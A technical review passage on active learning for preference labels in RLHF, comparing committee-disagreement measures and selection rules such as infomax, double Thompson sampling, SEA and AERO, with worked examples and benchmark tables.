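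The largest measured saving in human labels came from adding the new-prompt term, which turned a rule that did no better than random on Reddit into one that saved a third of the labels. Melo and colleagues also improved a dropout committee and a rule that picks extreme rewards by adding the same term. A developer whose batches contain many repeated prompts would therefore probably gain more from reducing the repetition than from switching between measures of disagreement.

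A fair comparison of the four scores would train one committee, build every batch with the same term for variety, and change only the measure of disagreement. This would cost little with the Reddit dataset because the human labels already exist.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have tested active selection in related settings, with mixed results. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trains a model that scores the individual steps of a solution. The researchers started with a pool of more than a million examples. They trained one model on 256,000 drawn from the actively selected data and another on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool, and the model trained on selected data was significantly better. The labels may have been more consistent than human preferences, because whether a step is correct is usually less a matter of taste than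 which of two summaries is better.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had almost no advantage over random selection when training language models of up to seven billion parameters. The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method took about 20 times as long per round. It prevented some training runs from collapsing with one of the weaker models, but did not produce responses that the judges preferred more often.

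This result is a poor test of committee disagreement. The method used no committee and chose the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference, which are the one-sided comparisons that BALD ranks low. The language model also wrote new responses throughout training, so there was no fixed pool. Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection worked well because these new responses were already informative.

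*ActiveDPO* (2025) offers a simpler reason why gains may be small on preference data. It predicts that different active methods will perform about equally well when labels are very noisy. It also reports that two versions of the same language model gained markedly different amounts from the same sets of comparisons. A batch selected by one committee may therefore be less useful for training another model. This matters to developers who use small networks to choose comparisons and then train a much larger reward model on them.

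## Systems that generate responses while they learn

In the fixed-pool experiments, the committee scored comparisons that already existed. Many newer systems have the policy write several responses to each prompt in every round. The system then has to choose which prompts to get labels for and which two responses to compare, and the responses improve as the policy learns.

The purpose of a label also changes. A label is worth collecting if it leads the policy to write better responses, even if it barely changes the reward model's average error.

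### Disagreement about responses the policy should avoid

Suppose a committee of four gives these rewards to four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| S | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The committee members disagree most about R and S. BALD is 0.50 nats for that pair and 0.11 nats for P and Q, and logit variance is 9 for R and S and 1 for P and Q. But every member ranks both R and S below P and Q, so having a person compare R and S would not change which response the policy should write. It also would not resolve the disagreement about P and Q, because members 1 and 3 agree about R and S but disagree about P and Q.

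In another committee, the members that favour P might also be the ones that favour R. An answer about R and S would then show which members to trust about P and Q more reliably than asking about P and Q directly. This is the best argument for seeking information regardless of the quality of the responses.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) is a theoretical paper that takes the opposite approach. Its algorithm aims to reduce uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy, and the paper proves that the total loss during learning grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. It also proves that existing optimistic methods, which favour responses that might be very good, can explore inefficiently. The proofs cover a simplified problem in which the prompt does not vary.

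### Double Thompson sampling against infomax

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in an early experiment. A small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a rule chose two of them for labelling. The language model never changed, so the system improved only because its reward model got better at picking the best of 100 responses.

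The information-seeking rule, which they call infomax, selects the pair with the highest probability variance across a committee of ten small networks. Its rival, double Thompson sampling, looks for two responses that could each be the best:

1. Pick a committee member at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick a member at random again and take its favourite.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, take a random response instead.

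In the example above, infomax would compare R with S, while double Thompson sampling would almost certainly compare P with Q. Double Thompson sampling resembles vote entropy in that it depends on which response each member ranks first, not on the size of the rewards.

They also tested passive selection, which takes two responses straight from the language model, and Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward model and favours responses with high predicted rewards. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro labelled the comparisons, choosing with Bradley-Terry probabilities. When it labelled the same comparison twice, the two answers matched only about 62% of the time, so it was much noisier than the labellers in most control experiments.

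Over five runs, infomax did very well early but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match passive selection's performance with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax keeps refining its estimates for responses that earlier answers have shown to be poor.

The experiment's design may have exaggerated the gap. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 labels, so if infomax concentrated on poor responses, the model could have lost what it had learned about good ones. The experiment also measured success by the quality of the best of 100 responses, which depends only on the top of the ranking, where double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels.

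After 40,000 labels, the experiment's committee predicted single answers about as well as one reward model did, but it was much better at predicting several answers jointly. Joint prediction requires information about which answers tend to go together. A committee can capture this if its members disagree in meaningful ways, whereas a single reward model treats each answer as independent of the others.

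### Choosing pairs for a policy that keeps improving

Two years later, several of the same researchers used the infomax formula again, this time with a policy that learned. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 responses, giving 120 possible pairs. A committee of 100 scored the pairs, and the pair whose predicted preference probability had the highest variance across members went to a simulated labeller, which chose between the two responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The reward model and the policy updated after every 64 labels.

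With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched offline training with 200,000. The offline version collected all its labels on responses from the original policy, so the tenfold reduction in labels includes the benefit of fresh responses, as well as that of a change to the policy update that stopped performance from collapsing partway through training. A control that updated continually but labelled random pairs from the same 16 responses also did much better than offline training. Infomax's improvement over that control is better evidence than the tenfold reduction that selecting pairs by disagreement helps.

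Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extrapolating fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 prompts in their training set.

In one of their examples, the task is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest probability variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Labeling the first pair would show little more than which wording the labeler prefers.

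The experiment did not include double Thompson sampling, so it does not overturn the 2024 result. But infomax's main weakness should matter less when the policy learns, because infomax will select responses like R and S for labeling less often as the policy stops generating them.

The way this policy learns also weakens the case for logit variance. Apart from a small constant, the reward model's signal to the policy is the predicted preference minus one half. Increasing the reward difference from 5 to 7 raises that signal only from 0.493 to 0.499. Accurate estimates of large margins therefore matter very little here, although they can matter when the policy maximises raw rewards, as described earlier.

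The system buys one label for every prompt, and Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work.

### SEA combines the two rules

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, argue that the right selection rule depends on who sees the responses. Double Thompson sampling suits a chatbot that asks its own users to compare two responses, because both should be good. Paid annotators can read a poor response if the comparison is informative.

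For paid annotators, the SEA system chooses the first response by one step of Thompson sampling. The second is the response whose predicted probability of being preferred to the first has the highest variance across the committee. If the first response is P in the example, SEA picks Q, because the probability variance is 0.053 for that pair and only 0.002 for P against R or S. Because SEA starts with a likely winner, it avoids comparing R with S, a pair the committee disagrees about.

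Liu and colleagues trained models with one to seven billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The committee had 20 members, and the policy wrote 20 responses to each post. With between a fifth and a half as many labels, SEA matched the win rates of a continually updated policy without active selection. SEA also generates some labels itself. After the first 1,000, it requests external labels for 70% of comparisons and has randomly chosen committee members label the rest, which train only the policy.

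They also compared three selection rules on the smallest model:

| Rule | Quality of responses shown during training | Speed at which the policy improved |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Slowest |
| Highest logit variance over all pairs | Worst | Second |
| SEA's combination | Between the two | Fastest |

Logit variance improved the policy more than double Thompson sampling did, but infomax had done worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their labels only to train a reward model, whereas SEA also trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, using DPO or a similar method. Liu and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling tends to pair two good responses, which gives DPO and similar methods little to learn from.

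The table does not show whether logit variance or probability variance is the better measure. SEA's combination uses probability variance and also fixes the first response, and either change could explain its lead.

The labeller in this test was a reward model that always picked the response with the higher reward. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the labeller. Results varied more between runs, but SEA still needed the fewest labels.

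### AERO also decides which prompts need a label

SEA buys labels for a fixed share of comparisons, whether or not the committee is uncertain about them. AERO, the system that Singhal and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses vote entropy to decide which prompts need a paid label. After a short initial period of labelling everything, it processes each batch of 128 prompts as follows:

1. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt.
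2. Each of the 20 committee members votes for the response it scores highest, and the entropy of these votes is the prompt's score.
3. A cut-off divides the prompts into a high-disagreement group and a low-disagreement group.
4. For each high-disagreement prompt, a random member's favourite becomes the first response.
5. The 0.6-nat entropy filter described earlier rules out any second response that nearly ties with the first.
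6. Of the remaining responses, the one with the highest logit variance against the first becomes the second response, and the labeller compares the two.
7. For each low-disagreement prompt, the committee labels a pair itself. It uses the pair whose mean prediction is furthest from 0.5, after the same filter.
8. All the labels train the policy, but only the paid ones train the committee.

The cut-off in step 3 comes from Otsu's method, which Otsu designed in 1979 to separate light from dark areas in images. It chooses the division that maximises

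w_low × w_high × (m_high − m_low)²,

where w is each group's share of the prompts and m is its mean score. For scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, dividing the list in the middle gives 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16, more than any other division.

When each committee member votes for the best response, the prompt score reflects disagreement that could affect the policy. In the example with P, Q, R and S, the four members split 2–2 between P and Q, so vote entropy is 0.693 nats. If all four preferred P, the entropy would be zero, even if they still disagreed about R and S.

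AERO's choice of the second response fits this aim less well. Logit variance is 1 for P against Q but 2.5 for P against R or S, because the members differ more about how far R and S fall short. AERO would therefore request a label comparing P with R or S, although every member already agrees that P is better. The disagreement for which the prompt was selected would remain. SEA's probability variance, or BALD, would choose Q.

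The filter can have a similar effect when the votes split because the two best responses are almost equally good. Vote entropy is high, so the prompt goes to the labeller, but the filter removes the near-tie and the labeller compares one of the good responses with a different response. This avoids a toss-up, but the prompt may not have needed a paid label.

### AERO's savings and its random control

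Singhal and colleagues tested the final policies on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares each response with a reference response. The table gives win rates adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers, with the number of paid labels in brackets. Online DPO uses a paid label for every prompt to compare two ordinary responses from the current policy.

| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
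|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.14 | 12.85 (64,000) | 14.23 (45,300) | 15.32 (31,500) |
| Llama, 1 billion | 8.06 | 8.81 (64,000) | 11.54 (45,300) | 11.71 (27,300) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.71 | 40.47 (38,400) | 44.36 (27,300) | 44.39 (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored at least as well. Only the Qwen result suggests that AERO produced a better policy, with a lead of about two and a half standard errors over three runs of each method. The two methods scored almost the same on both Llama models, and the larger model had only one run. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter policies were hard to tell apart from one another or from the model before training.

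AERO and SEA differ in how they choose prompts, filter pairs and create free labels, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of vote entropy. Singhal and colleagues came closer with a control experiment on the smallest Llama model, in which they chose the prompts for the labeller at random, sent the same proportion as AERO, and kept everything else the same. Averaged across three runs, AERO had a higher win rate at every label budget the two versions shared, and it did better overall in each pair of runs. This is good evidence that vote entropy finds prompts on which a paid label is more useful than usual.

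Removing AERO's filter for near-ties made little difference until the second half of training, when the version with the filter had a small lead. The filter might help more with a labeller that makes mistakes.

Singhal and colleagues also report that prompts sent to the labeller had about six times the vote entropy of the others, and that the pairs labelled on them had about twice the BALD score. They take this as evidence that vote entropy tracks epistemic uncertainty. The sixfold gap is weak evidence because it results largely from AERO sorting the prompts by vote entropy. The twofold gap is also weak evidence, because AERO gives the labeller pairs with high variance and the committee pairs with confident predictions, so BALD would probably differ between the groups even if the prompts did not.

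The committee's labels give a more direct check on whether low disagreement means few errors. Singhal and colleagues had the simulated labeller answer 6,381 comparisons that the committee had labelled. The two agreed on 76.4%, so the committee got nearly a quarter wrong, even though it had picked the pair it was most confident about from up to 190 for each prompt. Its members evidently share some mistakes, and AERO does not request labels to correct them when the members' votes agree.

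The label budget may have mattered less than the table suggests. AERO sent about 46% of prompts to the labeller on average, before filtering. In single runs, Singhal and colleagues instead sent the 15%, 25% or 65% of prompts with the highest vote entropy. The 15% run used 10,400 labels and reached a win rate of 66.2%, as judged by the reward model that also supplied the labels. AERO's usual version used about 27,000 labels and reached 63.8% to 64.6%, so most of the extra labels seem to have added little. No run selected 15% of prompts at random, so it is unclear how much careful selection matters with so few labels.

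AERO's ablations change the filter, the routing, the share of paid labels or the way the committee labels pairs. None replaces vote entropy with BALD, logit variance or any other measure of disagreement, so AERO's success supports vote entropy over random choice but not over those other measures. The labeller also made no errors, which should suit vote entropy best, and Singhal and colleagues name noisy or human labels as a next step.

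### Pairs that teach the reward model but not the policy

ActiveUltraFeedback, which Melikidze and colleagues built, shows how much the data that suits a reward model can differ from the data that suits a policy. Its 30 language models write the responses but do not learn from the labels, and the system selects one pair of responses for each prompt. A large language model scores both responses for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the one with the higher average becomes the preferred response. The researchers then train a new reward model and a new policy separately on the finished dataset.

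The committee has 20 members. The information-seeking rule, InfoMax, has almost the same name as the 2024 rule but a different formula, based on the reward bounds described earlier. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the members' rewards for two responses, and β sets the width of the bounds, it selects the pair with the highest value of

sigmoid(Δ̄ + β(s₁ + s₂)) − sigmoid(Δ̄ − β(s₁ + s₂)).

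This is the range of plausible predicted preferences, so it most resembles probability variance. But separate bounds count differences in offset as disagreement. If each member gives two responses equal rewards, but the size of that reward differs between members, the score is still 0.76 when s₁ = s₂ = 1 and β = 1. A term in the training loss limits this problem by keeping each member's rewards centred near zero.

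The table compares InfoMax with random selection and four other rules. Double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, which this work introduces, are designed to select pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. MaxMinLCB pairs a response that should do well against every rival with its toughest opponent. The quality columns give the judge's average scores out of 5. The gains are improvements over the starting model, measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and averaged over four benchmarks for a policy trained with DPO.

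| Rule | Quality of preferred response | Quality of rejected response | Reward model gain | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.339 | 0.120 |

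InfoMax produced a slightly better reward model than random selection but a clearly worse policy. Its reward-model lead of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. With two other sets of prompts, InfoMax led by 0.021 and 0.031 on reward models and again trailed on policies.

The quality scores suggest why. InfoMax often picked responses from small, older language models, whose erratic quality made the committee uncertain. DPO trains the policy to favour the preferred response over the rejected one, so the policy gains little when the preferred response is mediocre. Double Thompson sampling paired two excellent responses, which left only a small difference for DPO to learn from. Double reverse Thompson sampling avoids both problems by pairing a response that could be the best with one that could be the worst.

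The two new rules also have the highest reward-model scores in the table. This is surprising because they favour one-sided comparisons, which BALD ranks low. But when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, both below InfoMax's 0.297 in the main comparison. The settings may have differed between the two experiments, so the ranking of these three rules for reward models is uncertain.

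The policy results are clearer, but they apply to policies that train directly on the labelled pairs. Random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself, but only on large datasets. A system with a separate reward model can also train the reward model and the policy on different pairs. Asghari and colleagues collected labels for the pairs with the most disagreement and trained the reward model on them. They then used that model to judge other pairs for the policy to learn from, including pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.
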